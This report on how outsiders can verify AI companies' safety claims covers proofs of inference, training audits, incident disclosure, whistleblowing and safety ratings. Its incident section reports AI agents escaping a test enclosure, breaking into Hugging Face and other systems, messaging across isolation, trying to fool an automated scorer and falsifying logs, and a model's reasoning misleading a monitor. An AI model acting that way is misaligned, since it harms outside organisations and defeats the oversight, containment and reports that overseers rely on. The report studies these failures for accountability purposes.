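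*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that takes milliseconds. Earlier systems were slower, and the paper measured one of them, zkLLM, at 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion weights. However, the new method relies on an assumption about how distinguishable different models' internal values are, which is weaker support than standard cryptography provides.

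Long answers are a bigger problem, because a model repeats its calculation for every token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights, and calls such proofs impractical for commercial use. *NanoZK* (2026) divides a model into layers so that many computers can work on the proof at once, which shortens the wait without reducing the total work. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims to support a model with 671 billion weights and to keep the proof the same size however large the model is, though a small proof can still take a long time to produce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that these methods showed promise for audits at the highest assurance levels but were not yet efficient enough for use at scale.

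A company can avoid most of the extra computing by proving only a random sample of its answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced a system's output by less than 1%. Suppose the dictation company secretly uses a cheaper model for one request in ten. If auditors check 100 random requests, and each check reliably detects the cheaper model, they have less than one chance in 30,000 of missing the practice. But they would probably miss it if the company used the cheaper model for only one patient.

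### Checking how a company trained its models

Some claims are about how a model was trained. The dictation company might say it never trained on patients' recordings, or an AI developer might say it kept a training run below an agreed size. Testing the finished model can't settle either claim.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training exist, but only for tiny models. According to Liang and colleagues, one system takes 882 seconds to prove each training step of a model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a million-step run would take 28 years.

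Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on records and inspections instead. Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce limits on training, including limits agreed between rival countries. The system has four parts:

- Chips save copies of the weights in their memory at random moments and keep hashes of these snapshots for inspectors.
- Developers keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
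- Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for snapshots and signs of tampering. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot, and the inspectors verify it, for example by recomputing parts of the run.
- Governments track chips from the few factories that make them, so that developers can't hide any.

Inspectors need to check surprisingly few chips to catch a large run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100 chips and secretly continues training for another 10²⁵ operations after reaching an agreed limit. To do this within 30 days, it needs about 3,800 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold evidence of the violation, or 3.6% of all the developer's chips. The chance that *s* randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is:

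1 − (1 − 0.036)ˢ

For 63 chips, this is about 90%. Shavit estimates that roughly 232 inspectors could watch for runs of this size across 10 million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The sample is useful only if it covers the right chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, many without the necessary security features. Inspectors also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring. A developer could train a forbidden model on exempt or unregistered chips while every inspected chip passed.

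Verifying a transcript is harder than repeating a sum. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs with different random starting points produce different, equally valid weights. A transcript can record the starting point, but different chips still add numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. Inspectors have to distinguish the resulting small discrepancies from cheating.

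*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first measures how much gradients, the values that determine how each step changes the weights, vary between chips when training is done honestly. The company doing the training then saves its progress at intervals and commits to these records. After that, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will recompute, and the committee rejects any whose gradients differ by more than the measured variation. For a modelled run of a million steps, adjusting 25 million weights in a model with 4 billion, recomputing 5% of the run added 14.3% to the total computation.

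Su and colleagues detected every kind of tampering they tried in the intervals they recomputed. But the committee would recompute only 25 of the million-step run's 500 intervals. In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's answer to a chosen question by tampering with 100 steps, and its overall accuracy barely changed. Tampering that brief can fit inside one interval, which the committee would have a 95% chance of skipping. Su and colleagues therefore want the company to pay a deposit, about $493 in their example, and lose it if caught tampering. This might deter a contractor who wants to save money, but not someone determined to plant a hidden fault. Their method also gives the committee access to training data, so it couldn't be used for patients' recordings unless the committee could lawfully hear them.

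Two reports address some of these problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes recomputing parts of a run in a data centre that both sides trust, which could protect secret data. It estimates that having chips log their weights, as Shavit proposed, is one to five years away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds rules that make transcripts harder to fake, such as requiring the developer to use training data in a verifiably random order.

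### What each method assumes

The costs below come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is cheapest for a given job.

| Method | What it can establish | Measured cost | What outsiders must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test in a secure enclave** | The committed model got this result on the agreed test | 1–8% less output on recent GPUs if well configured; about 48 times the price in a prototype without GPUs, with 8 billion weights | The chip's manufacturer is honest and its security holds; someone competent has read the program |
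| **Zero-knowledge proof** | The same, without relying on a chip | 41–59 seconds for 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, for 512 tokens, estimated from parts | The cryptography is sound and the software implements it correctly |
| **Logs and sampled recomputation** | The sampled parts of a declared training run happened as recorded | 14.3% more computing to check 5% of a run that adjusted 25 million weights in a model with 4 billion | Most of the committee is honest; to rule out secret runs, inspectors know about all the relevant chips |

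All three also leave open whether customers get the model the company tested or trained. The dictation company could commit to version 8, pass the pharmacists' test, and then serve hospitals a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software-only method that lets users reliably detect this substitution when the provider is determined to hide it, and describes enclaves as the most robust solution. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, customers' requests also go to an enclave, which runs only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each reply then carries its own attestation. This would also reveal if an employee had installed the wrong version by mistake.

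### What the proof leaves out

Even if every assumption holds, the proof shows only that a computation happened as stated. If the pharmacists made their recordings in a quiet room, for example, four errors out of 2,000 would be weak evidence of how many errors to expect when a tired doctor dictates in a noisy ward. Liang and colleagues warn that a certificate from their system is evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee that a model is safe.

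A company can also prove one true result and leave out the others. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading developer privately tested 27 versions of its model on a popular public ranking and published only the best score. If the dictation company did this with secure enclaves, its attestation would be genuine and its claim about version 8 would be true, but hospitals might wrongly conclude that its versions usually do this well. A log of every test would help. It should include tests that start but never finish, because whoever rents an enclave can switch it off. The log still couldn't cover tests that the company runs elsewhere.

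Technical proofs about what a company discloses can't show that it has disclosed everything. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. For instance, someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and no proof about the computers inside would reveal it. They recommend combining technical checks with rewards for employees who report what a company has left out.

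How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose the dictation company tells hospitals that none of its staff can listen to patients' recordings. It could run its whole transcription service in an enclave, using a published program that doesn't store recordings and sends out only the notes, which go back to the hospital. The hospital's computers would check the attestation and then encrypt each recording so that only the enclave could read it. When the enclave shut down, the chip would destroy the key that protects the enclave's memory, making any data left there unreadable.

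This is better evidence than the company's promise to delete recordings within thirty days. An outsider can verify that a program deleted a file, but not that nobody copied it first. With the enclave, staff never have a readable copy. The hospital controls what it sends, so it can make sure every recording goes through the enclave. It still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers keep finding new attacks on enclaves. Someone also has to check other routes, such as a doctor emailing a recording to customer support.

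A claim that the company makes careful release decisions is much harder to prove. The public log could show that version 8 passed the pharmacists' test before its release, but a company that made no other checks could prove the same thing. The log wouldn't show whether managers had chosen an easy pass mark, ignored a danger that the test doesn't cover, or overruled the head of testing. To find out, an auditor would have to read release checklists and records of staff concerns, and interview the people involved.

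The proof also cannot show whether the company would keep running the test under pressure. The hospital could protect itself by setting its computers to refuse any version without a passing attestation. The company would then have to keep running the test to keep the hospital's business, whatever its managers thought of the test.

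## Incidents, insiders and track record

The hospital's purchasing manager might hear from a former tester that the dictation company's head of testing objected to a release, or begin to suspect it when one ward finds three wrong doses in a week. She wouldn't learn of the objection from a published test result. This evidence is valuable partly because the company didn't choose to give it to her. A careless company can choose flattering figures for its safety report, but it has no such control over which doses go wrong in hospitals or what its former staff tell a journalist.

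Such evidence is patchy, however, because someone has to notice the wrong dose, trace it to the system and decide to speak. Some who speak also want to hurt the company, perhaps because it dismissed them or they now work for a competitor. A former employee's complaint is strong evidence against a company only if careful companies rarely attract similar complaints.

### How the public learned of the 2026 incidents

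On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know which model was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) relates this from OpenAI's later technical report. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test at the time and didn't yet know that its own AI agents had carried out the attack. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators linked the agents to the attack on 20 July, and the company announced the link on 21 July.

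Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it implied. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings. Clark's point about internal routes for bad news applies here.

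On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to review its past cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and got into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth case.

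| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who disclosed it first | Independent findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face** | 11–13 July 2026 | Some staff saw warning signs in late May; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | Hugging Face's technical account on 29 July; METR's report on 26 August |
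| **Anthropic's first three incidents** | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | Anthropic, on 30 July | METR agreed to investigate, as Anthropic announced in September |
| **Anthropic's fourth incident** | January 2026 | August | Anthropic, on 9 September | Part of the same METR investigation |

Some other incidents were first made public by outsiders rather than the developer. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI had chosen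 not to disclose the hijackings until Reuters reported them.

### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited METR to study the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

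METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. After reading the agents' written reasoning, METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, although early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), described models looking for those answers. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it.

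OpenAI's account contains much of the same information, but a reader who had only that account couldn't tell whether OpenAI had picked the evidence to suit itself. METR was able to test this. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of agents' activity, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out that these were incomplete, and OpenAI eventually brought the total to about 1,300. METR then picked 100 messages at random and checked whether its records included the agents that had sent them. It estimated that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

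METR also examined whether the records were reliable. It estimated that agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of them, though all the cases it found were small experiments. Hugging Face's records provided another check. The company said it had cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, which matched the activity METR saw in OpenAI's records.

OpenAI controlled what METR could investigate. It set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked METR to add. The investigators therefore didn't examine the agents' behaviour in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI had responded well. They also couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR stated that the report marks every important redaction. Readers were better able to judge this report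 than the heavily redacted one on Anthropic that METR published in November.

As a result, METR learned much more about the agents than about OpenAI. The most important evidence about the company is OpenAI's own account that staff saw warning signs in May and the leaders responsible didn't learn of them or grasp what they meant. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR didn't verify that claim, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for it.

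The records were so long that the investigators relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the analysis was deceptive. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

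The Decoder reports that, for more thorough investigations, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR was able to interview staff and read most of the records.

### What an admission shows

When a company admits to an incident, the incident counts against its competence, but the admission counts in favour of its honesty. How much the admission counts depends on what would have happened if the company had kept quiet.

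A company's admission of an error is stronger evidence of candour when outsiders could not have traced the error themselves. Suppose a hospital has already traced a wrong dose to a company's dictation system. Perhaps 95% of candid companies would then admit the error, but so would 80% of secretive ones, because denial would be pointless. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so an admission raises a 50% chance that the company is candid to only 54%. If nobody outside the company could have traced the error, perhaps 90% of candid companies would still admit it, but only 20% of secretive ones would. The ratio would then be 4.5, and an admission would raise the chance from 50% to 82%.

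OpenAI's admission of 21 July is closer to the first case. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI had good reason to expect someone to trace the agents. It deserves some credit for speaking up within a day or so of making the connection, but a secretive company might have done the same.

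Anthropic's admission is closer to the second case. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the company could probably have kept quiet for some time. The admission was still easier to make in July than it would have been in April. OpenAI had just taken most of the criticism, other developers could expect questions about their own tests, and Anthropic's post listed several ways its incidents compared well with OpenAI's.

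Part of that comparison no longer holds. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Its models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as an explanation for their actions. In September Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims. After more tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly. The correction made Anthropic look worse, so it is some evidence of honesty, though METR was about to study the same records and might have reached that conclusion first. Outsiders should treat a company's first explanation of an incident as provisional, even when the company seems sincere.

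A company that admits one incident may be hiding another. Reuters published its story about the German wiki within about two weeks of OpenAI's long report on Hugging Face. A reader who took that report as a sign that OpenAI would disclose all such incidents would have been wrong.

### When a low count is reassuring

A company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so comparing companies by how many they have reported can mislead. Suppose two dictation companies each process a million notes a year. One system makes ten dangerous errors and its maker finds eight of them, while the other makes 40 and its maker finds four. If both companies publish everything they find, the safer system will appear twice as dangerous as the other.

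Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three to four because the company searched more. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group that also had internet access. Staff found the missing runs while collecting records for METR, so inviting an outside investigator helped to raise the count. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and used its own model, Claude, to examine the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which makes the count of four more reassuring than the earlier count of three.

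Dividing the number of incidents by the number of tests doesn't give a useful failure rate. BTW Media warns that a percentage based on three incidents in 141,006 runs would be falsely precise, because the runs differed in model, task and setup. The number of companies reporting incidents can also mislead. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that disclosures by two companies within nine days don't establish an industry-wide pattern. Anthropic searched for incidents because OpenAI had found something, so the two disclosures came close together even though Anthropic's incidents were up to several months old.

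A low count is reassuring to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- **The company searched where incidents would happen.** OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of its agents in many other settings, but not in the tests that led to the breach. The absence of an alert from that monitoring therefore meant nothing. In August METR reported no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during its own evaluations, and was careful to add that it had completed only an initial scan.
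- **The search would have found an incident if there had been one.** Anthropic's large scan passed a basic test of this by finding the four incidents it already knew about. One of its newer monitoring methods failed a similar test. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.
- **There were enough opportunities for something to go wrong.** If a pharmacist checks 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no wrong doses, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, since a system with that rate would pass about 5% of the time. If she notices only half of the errors in front of her, the rate could be as high as 2%.
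- **The company counts the same things as before.** Anthropic's statement that it found no other case of similar severity leaves room for milder ones. A company can also reduce its count by redefining an incident.
- **Somebody else could contradict the company.** Hugging Face could do this because it detected the intrusion itself. The organisations that noticed nothing couldn't.

Comparing two separate searches can sometimes show how many errors both missed. Suppose the dictation company finds 20 dangerous errors and hospitals find 15, with ten errors on both lists. The hospitals found half of the errors the company found, so if they also found half of all errors, the total is about 30. The two lists contain 25 different errors, which leaves about five that nobody has found. This calculation assumes the searches are independent and every error is equally easy to find. Both sides are more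 likely to spot the obvious errors, so the real number missed is probably higher.

### What insiders can see and say

Employees know things that victims and visiting investigators would struggle to find out, such as how long a test took, who asked for more time and who refused it. The OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May had information about the company that the public didn't get until August.

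Employment contracts keep most of this private. Companies reasonably need confidentiality clauses, which forbid staff to reveal secrets. Non-disparagement clauses go further and forbid even true criticism that reveals no secrets. When a company uses them, outsiders can infer very little from the silence of its former employees, who would have to stay quiet even if the company had been careless.

OpenAI used these clauses until 2024. That May, the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although the equity made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about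 the threat to people's equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the clause from its standard departure papers and released most former employees from it.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms against people who criticise them over risks, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed.

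California's SB 53 put some of this into law. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter.

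The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may fall outside it. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the developer has broken SB 53. A tester worried about occasional wrong doses would have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also doesn't protect interviews with journalists, so the attorney general may learn something that the hospital manager never hears. The manager benefits only if the report leads the company to fix the problem or the state to act publicly.

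### Who speaks, and why

Insiders who speak publicly are seldom typical of the staff. Suppose two AI developers each have 3,000 employees. At the careful one, 1% have a serious complaint about safety, and at the careless one, 10% do. A journalist looking for five critics could choose from 30 at the first company and 300 at the second, and could write much the same article about both. An open letter with 13 signatures has the same weakness. Outsiders would learn more from knowing what share of a company's safety staff had left, or whether several people who hadn't spoken to one another described the same event.

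Insiders' motives also matter, whether they have left the company or stayed. A dismissed researcher may want revenge, and the founder of a rival company may want customers. A current employee may hold shares that would lose value if the public learned what they know. Outsiders who discount critics because of their interests have the same reason to discount praise from current staff.

A speaker's motive matters less when outsiders can check the claim. The three fired researchers criticised OpenAI's agreements with evaluators, and anyone could compare their criticism with the terms. If they had described a private meeting instead, outsiders would have had to consider how much the researchers disliked the people in it.

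A sacrifice can help show that a speaker is sincere. Kokotajlo risked a great deal of money to remain free to criticise OpenAI, and someone who only wanted attention would probably have agreed not to criticise it. That doesn't show that his judgement of OpenAI was correct.

The content of a warning matters too. A researcher who resigns and says AI might destroy humanity is giving an opinion about the technology that could apply equally to every developer. If the same researcher says managers ended a particular test two weeks early, that is evidence about one company, and someone with access could look for a record of it.

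Investigators can also hear from insiders who would never sign a letter. Anthropic's agreement with METR over the four incidents allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. If METR chooses whom to interview, it can talk to employees who aren't angry enough to resign or senior enough to represent the company, and compare what they say with the records. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. The Indian Express notes that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation.

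### From past conduct to future conduct

Suppose the dictation company has completed its full tests before each of its last ten releases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple formula for predicting what it will do next. If someone has done a thing on *k* out of *n* occasions, the probability that they will do it on the next one is:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The formula assumes that the occasions are alike and that the observer started with no idea how often the person does it. With ten full tests out of ten, it gives 11/12, or about 92%.

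But suppose the next release is late, customers are complaining, and only two of the past ten releases happened under such pressure. If the manager counts only those two, the formula gives 3/4, or 75%. If she has no comparable releases to count, it gives 1/2, its starting assumption. The quiet releases are still evidence, since a company that skipped tests even when it had time would surely skip them when it didn't. The right figure is therefore probably between the figure for all ten releases and the figure for only the comparable ones, and closer to the lower one if she thinks pressure changes how the company acts.

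A change of leadership can make past behaviour a poor guide in the same way. How well the record still predicts behaviour depends on what produced it. The dictation company deletes recordings automatically, so the deletions would continue unless a new chief executive deliberately stopped them. If full testing depended on a stubborn head of testing, it might stop when she left.

Anthropic disclosed its four incidents before it went public in November 2026, so those disclosures are a weaker guide to how it will treat bad news now. Listed companies have legal duties to tell investors about important problems, but their share price falls when they do, which can give managers a financial reason to stay quiet.

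An AI developer's good record can become a less useful guide as its models grow more capable, even if its managers, owners and rules stay the same. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises, and its earliest known incident came about eleven months later. An accidental internet connection probably mattered less when a model could do little with it. OpenAI had tested the enclosure that its agents escaped from, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in it. Years of safe tests with weaker models can show that a developer takes care, but they are weak evidence that the same precautions will contain a stronger model.

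A bad record can become outdated too. OpenAI says that staff who receive one of its most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is still a promise, but the next incident will provide some evidence of whether OpenAI keeps it, because outsiders can compare detection times. In July OpenAI's alert came about eight days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the incidents it reported in July, and about seven to find the one from January. A drop in these delays to hours would be better evidence of improvement than any description of new procedures. Outsiders would still need to know which date the company is using, since OpenAI's delay is very different if it is counted as having known since late May, when a team first saw the message board.

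## Ratings, certificates and reliance on experts

The hospital's purchasing manager probably won't compare companies' detection times or read a 200-page system card herself. She will rely on someone who has, such as a journalist, a ratings organisation or a colleague at another hospital. Most people probably form their opinions of AI companies this way.

### How judgements pass from one observer to the next

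The Trustworthiness Assessment Model by Schlicker and colleagues has two levels. At the micro level, one observer judges one system through the four steps from relevance to utilisation. At the macro level, that judgement produces cues for other observers. For example, a certification body examines a system and issues a label, a buyer sees the label and recommends the system, and a colleague starts using it.

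Judgements about companies spread in the same way. Imagine that an auditor spends three months at the dictation company and writes a 60-page report, which states that she examined only the version for large hospitals. An analyst reads the report and gives the company four stars out of five. A trade magazine prints the rating without mentioning that limit, and the manager sees it there. A clinic that reads the magazine may think the audit covered its version too.

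Errors also build up along the chain. In the earlier example, a pass from an independent auditor raised the probability that a firm was sound from 50% to 83%. If the analyst reverses one audit result in ten, a pass reported by the analyst raises the probability to only 77%. If the magazine then reverses one in ten of the analyst's ratings, a pass reported there raises it to only 72%. The manager will be overconfident if she trusts the magazine as much as the audit, although nobody has lied to her.

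A good intermediary can add information as well as lose it. An analyst who knows the industry might notice that the auditor never asked about clinics, and lower the rating by a star.

### Two analysts who disagree

Two imaginary analysts, Rao and Lind, have studied the dictation company. Rao thinks it tests doses thoroughly, but Lind disagrees. The manager knows too little about testing to decide who is right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/expert problem and traces it to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

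Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and had good eyesight. He identifies five sources of similar evidence about experts.

The manager can start with the analysts' arguments. She can't follow their statistics, but she can see that Lind has criticised the company for recording its test doses in a quiet room, and that Rao has never replied. Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from how well experts answer each other, even if she can't judge the answers. This evidence is weak, though, because Lind may just be the better debater.

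Agreement from other experts is another source of evidence. Goldman warns that disciples who would repeat their leader's view whether or not it was true add no support to it. If six more analysts side with Rao, their agreement counts in his favour only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree with him if he were wrong.

Goldman's third source is the judgement of those qualified to assess the experts, including the universities and professional bodies that award credentials. Rao, unlike Lind, has a doctorate in speech recognition. This is good evidence that he understands the system, but not that he can tell when managers are cutting tests short. There is no long-established qualification for assessing AI companies.

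The manager should also look at the analysts' interests. Rao's firm sells advice to the dictation company, and Lind used to work for a competitor. The manager has reason to discount both opinions, so they give her little help in judging the company.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will happen, but can check whether it happens when predicted. Suppose both analysts rated the same 20 suppliers five years ago, and four of them have since turned out to test badly.

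| | Warned about the four bad suppliers | Warned about the 16 sound suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| **Lind** | 3 | 7 |
| **Rao** | 2 | 1 |

Lind caught more of the bad suppliers, but only by warning about half the market. He was about 1.7 times as likely to warn about a bad supplier as about a sound one. Rao was about 1.9 times as likely to approve a sound supplier as a bad one. If they make their mistakes independently, Lind's warning about the dictation company and Rao's approval almost cancel out. Because 80% of the suppliers in the group were sound, the manager started with an 80% chance that the company was sound, and the two opinions together would raise that to only 81%. The records are also short, and undiscovered bad testing would distort them.

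*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on problems like the manager's, because trying to solve them won't reliably make people's judgements better justified. The manager did end up almost where she began, but she also learned that neither analyst should sway her much, which is a good reason to pay for a test of her own.

### Anderson's easier tests

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she argues that citizens don't have to follow scientific reasoning to judge scientists' claims, as long as they can reliably identify what trustworthy experts agree on. She suggests looking at four things:

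- **Expertise.** Active researchers in the relevant field count for more than scientists in other fields, who count for more than laypeople. Leading researchers in the field count for most.
- **Honesty.** Conflicts of interest, past scientific fraud and persistent misrepresentation of opponents all count against a speaker.
- **Responsibility.** So do avoiding review by other experts and repeating a claim without answering the people who have refuted it.
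- **Consensus.** Citizens can then check whether the experts who pass these tests agree, for instance by looking for surveys of the field or statements by scientific academies.

Anderson applies her criteria to climate change and finds that anyone with an ordinary education who can use the web can easily apply them. But she reports that American public opinion on global warming differed from the scientific consensus, so people may not apply even easy tests.

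The tests of honesty and responsibility would work quite well on Rao and Lind. The manager could find out in an afternoon whether Rao still repeats his claim in every newsletter without mentioning the quiet room. The consensus test is much harder to transfer, because there may be no consensus about a particular AI company. Thousands of researchers have studied the climate and published their evidence, but only a handful of outsiders may have seen inside the company, often under confidentiality agreements.

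### The AI Safety Index

Ratings can spare buyers the work of choosing between individual experts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines the judgements of seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. At the beginning of December 2026, the institute still listed the summer edition as its latest.

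The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include scores on safety benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, protection of whistleblowers and, for the first time, military use of AI. Staff also sent each company 35 questions. Reviewers then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. The table below shows three of the six domains.

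| Company | Overall grade and score | Current harms | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C | C | D+ | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C | C- | D | Yes |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | F | Yes |
| **Z.ai** | D- (0.88) | C- | F | F | Yes |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | F | No |
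| **xAI** | F (0.65) | F | F | F | No |
| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | D- | F | F | No |
| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its text but a C in its table. The C looks right, since a C+ corresponds to 2.3 on the published scale. The industry's weakest domain was "existential safety", which means how well a company has prepared for systems that match or exceed human abilities.

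The reviewers could consider a company's conduct as well as its written policies. For example, they found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. If a company's report were false, the seven distinguished experts might base their grades on false information. The institute also says it struggles to distinguish bad practices from poor transparency. Mistral has published no safety framework, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that it was among the four companies that didn't respond to the survey. Answering the survey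 is one of the 37 indicators, so Mistral's F may partly reflect a lack of disclosure.

Readers can't fully reconstruct the grades either. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that all the reviewers gave a C, or that half gave high grades and half gave low ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers only companies' safety frameworks, but it gives reasons for each score so that others can check and repeat the ratings.

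An overall grade also depends on what the raters care about. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A hospital might reasonably disagree with that call, or think it irrelevant to buying software. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall score. If the manager ranked the companies only on current harms, she would put Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud above Meta, the reverse of the overall order. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* suggests using the Index to compare how vendors govern themselves, not to rank their products. Even for that purpose, the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to matter.

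### Why agreement can mislead

A buyer who doubts one rating may look for a second. Suppose the buyer starts at even odds that a supplier is sound, then finds two favourable ratings, each three times as likely if the supplier is sound as if it isn't. If the ratings are independent, the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But if both raters relied entirely on the same company report and would always reach the same verdict on it, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%.

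More ratings make this mistake worse. If ten ratings all repeat one company report, the odds are still only 3 to 1, but a reader who treats them as independent would calculate odds of 59,049 to 1, which is close to certainty.

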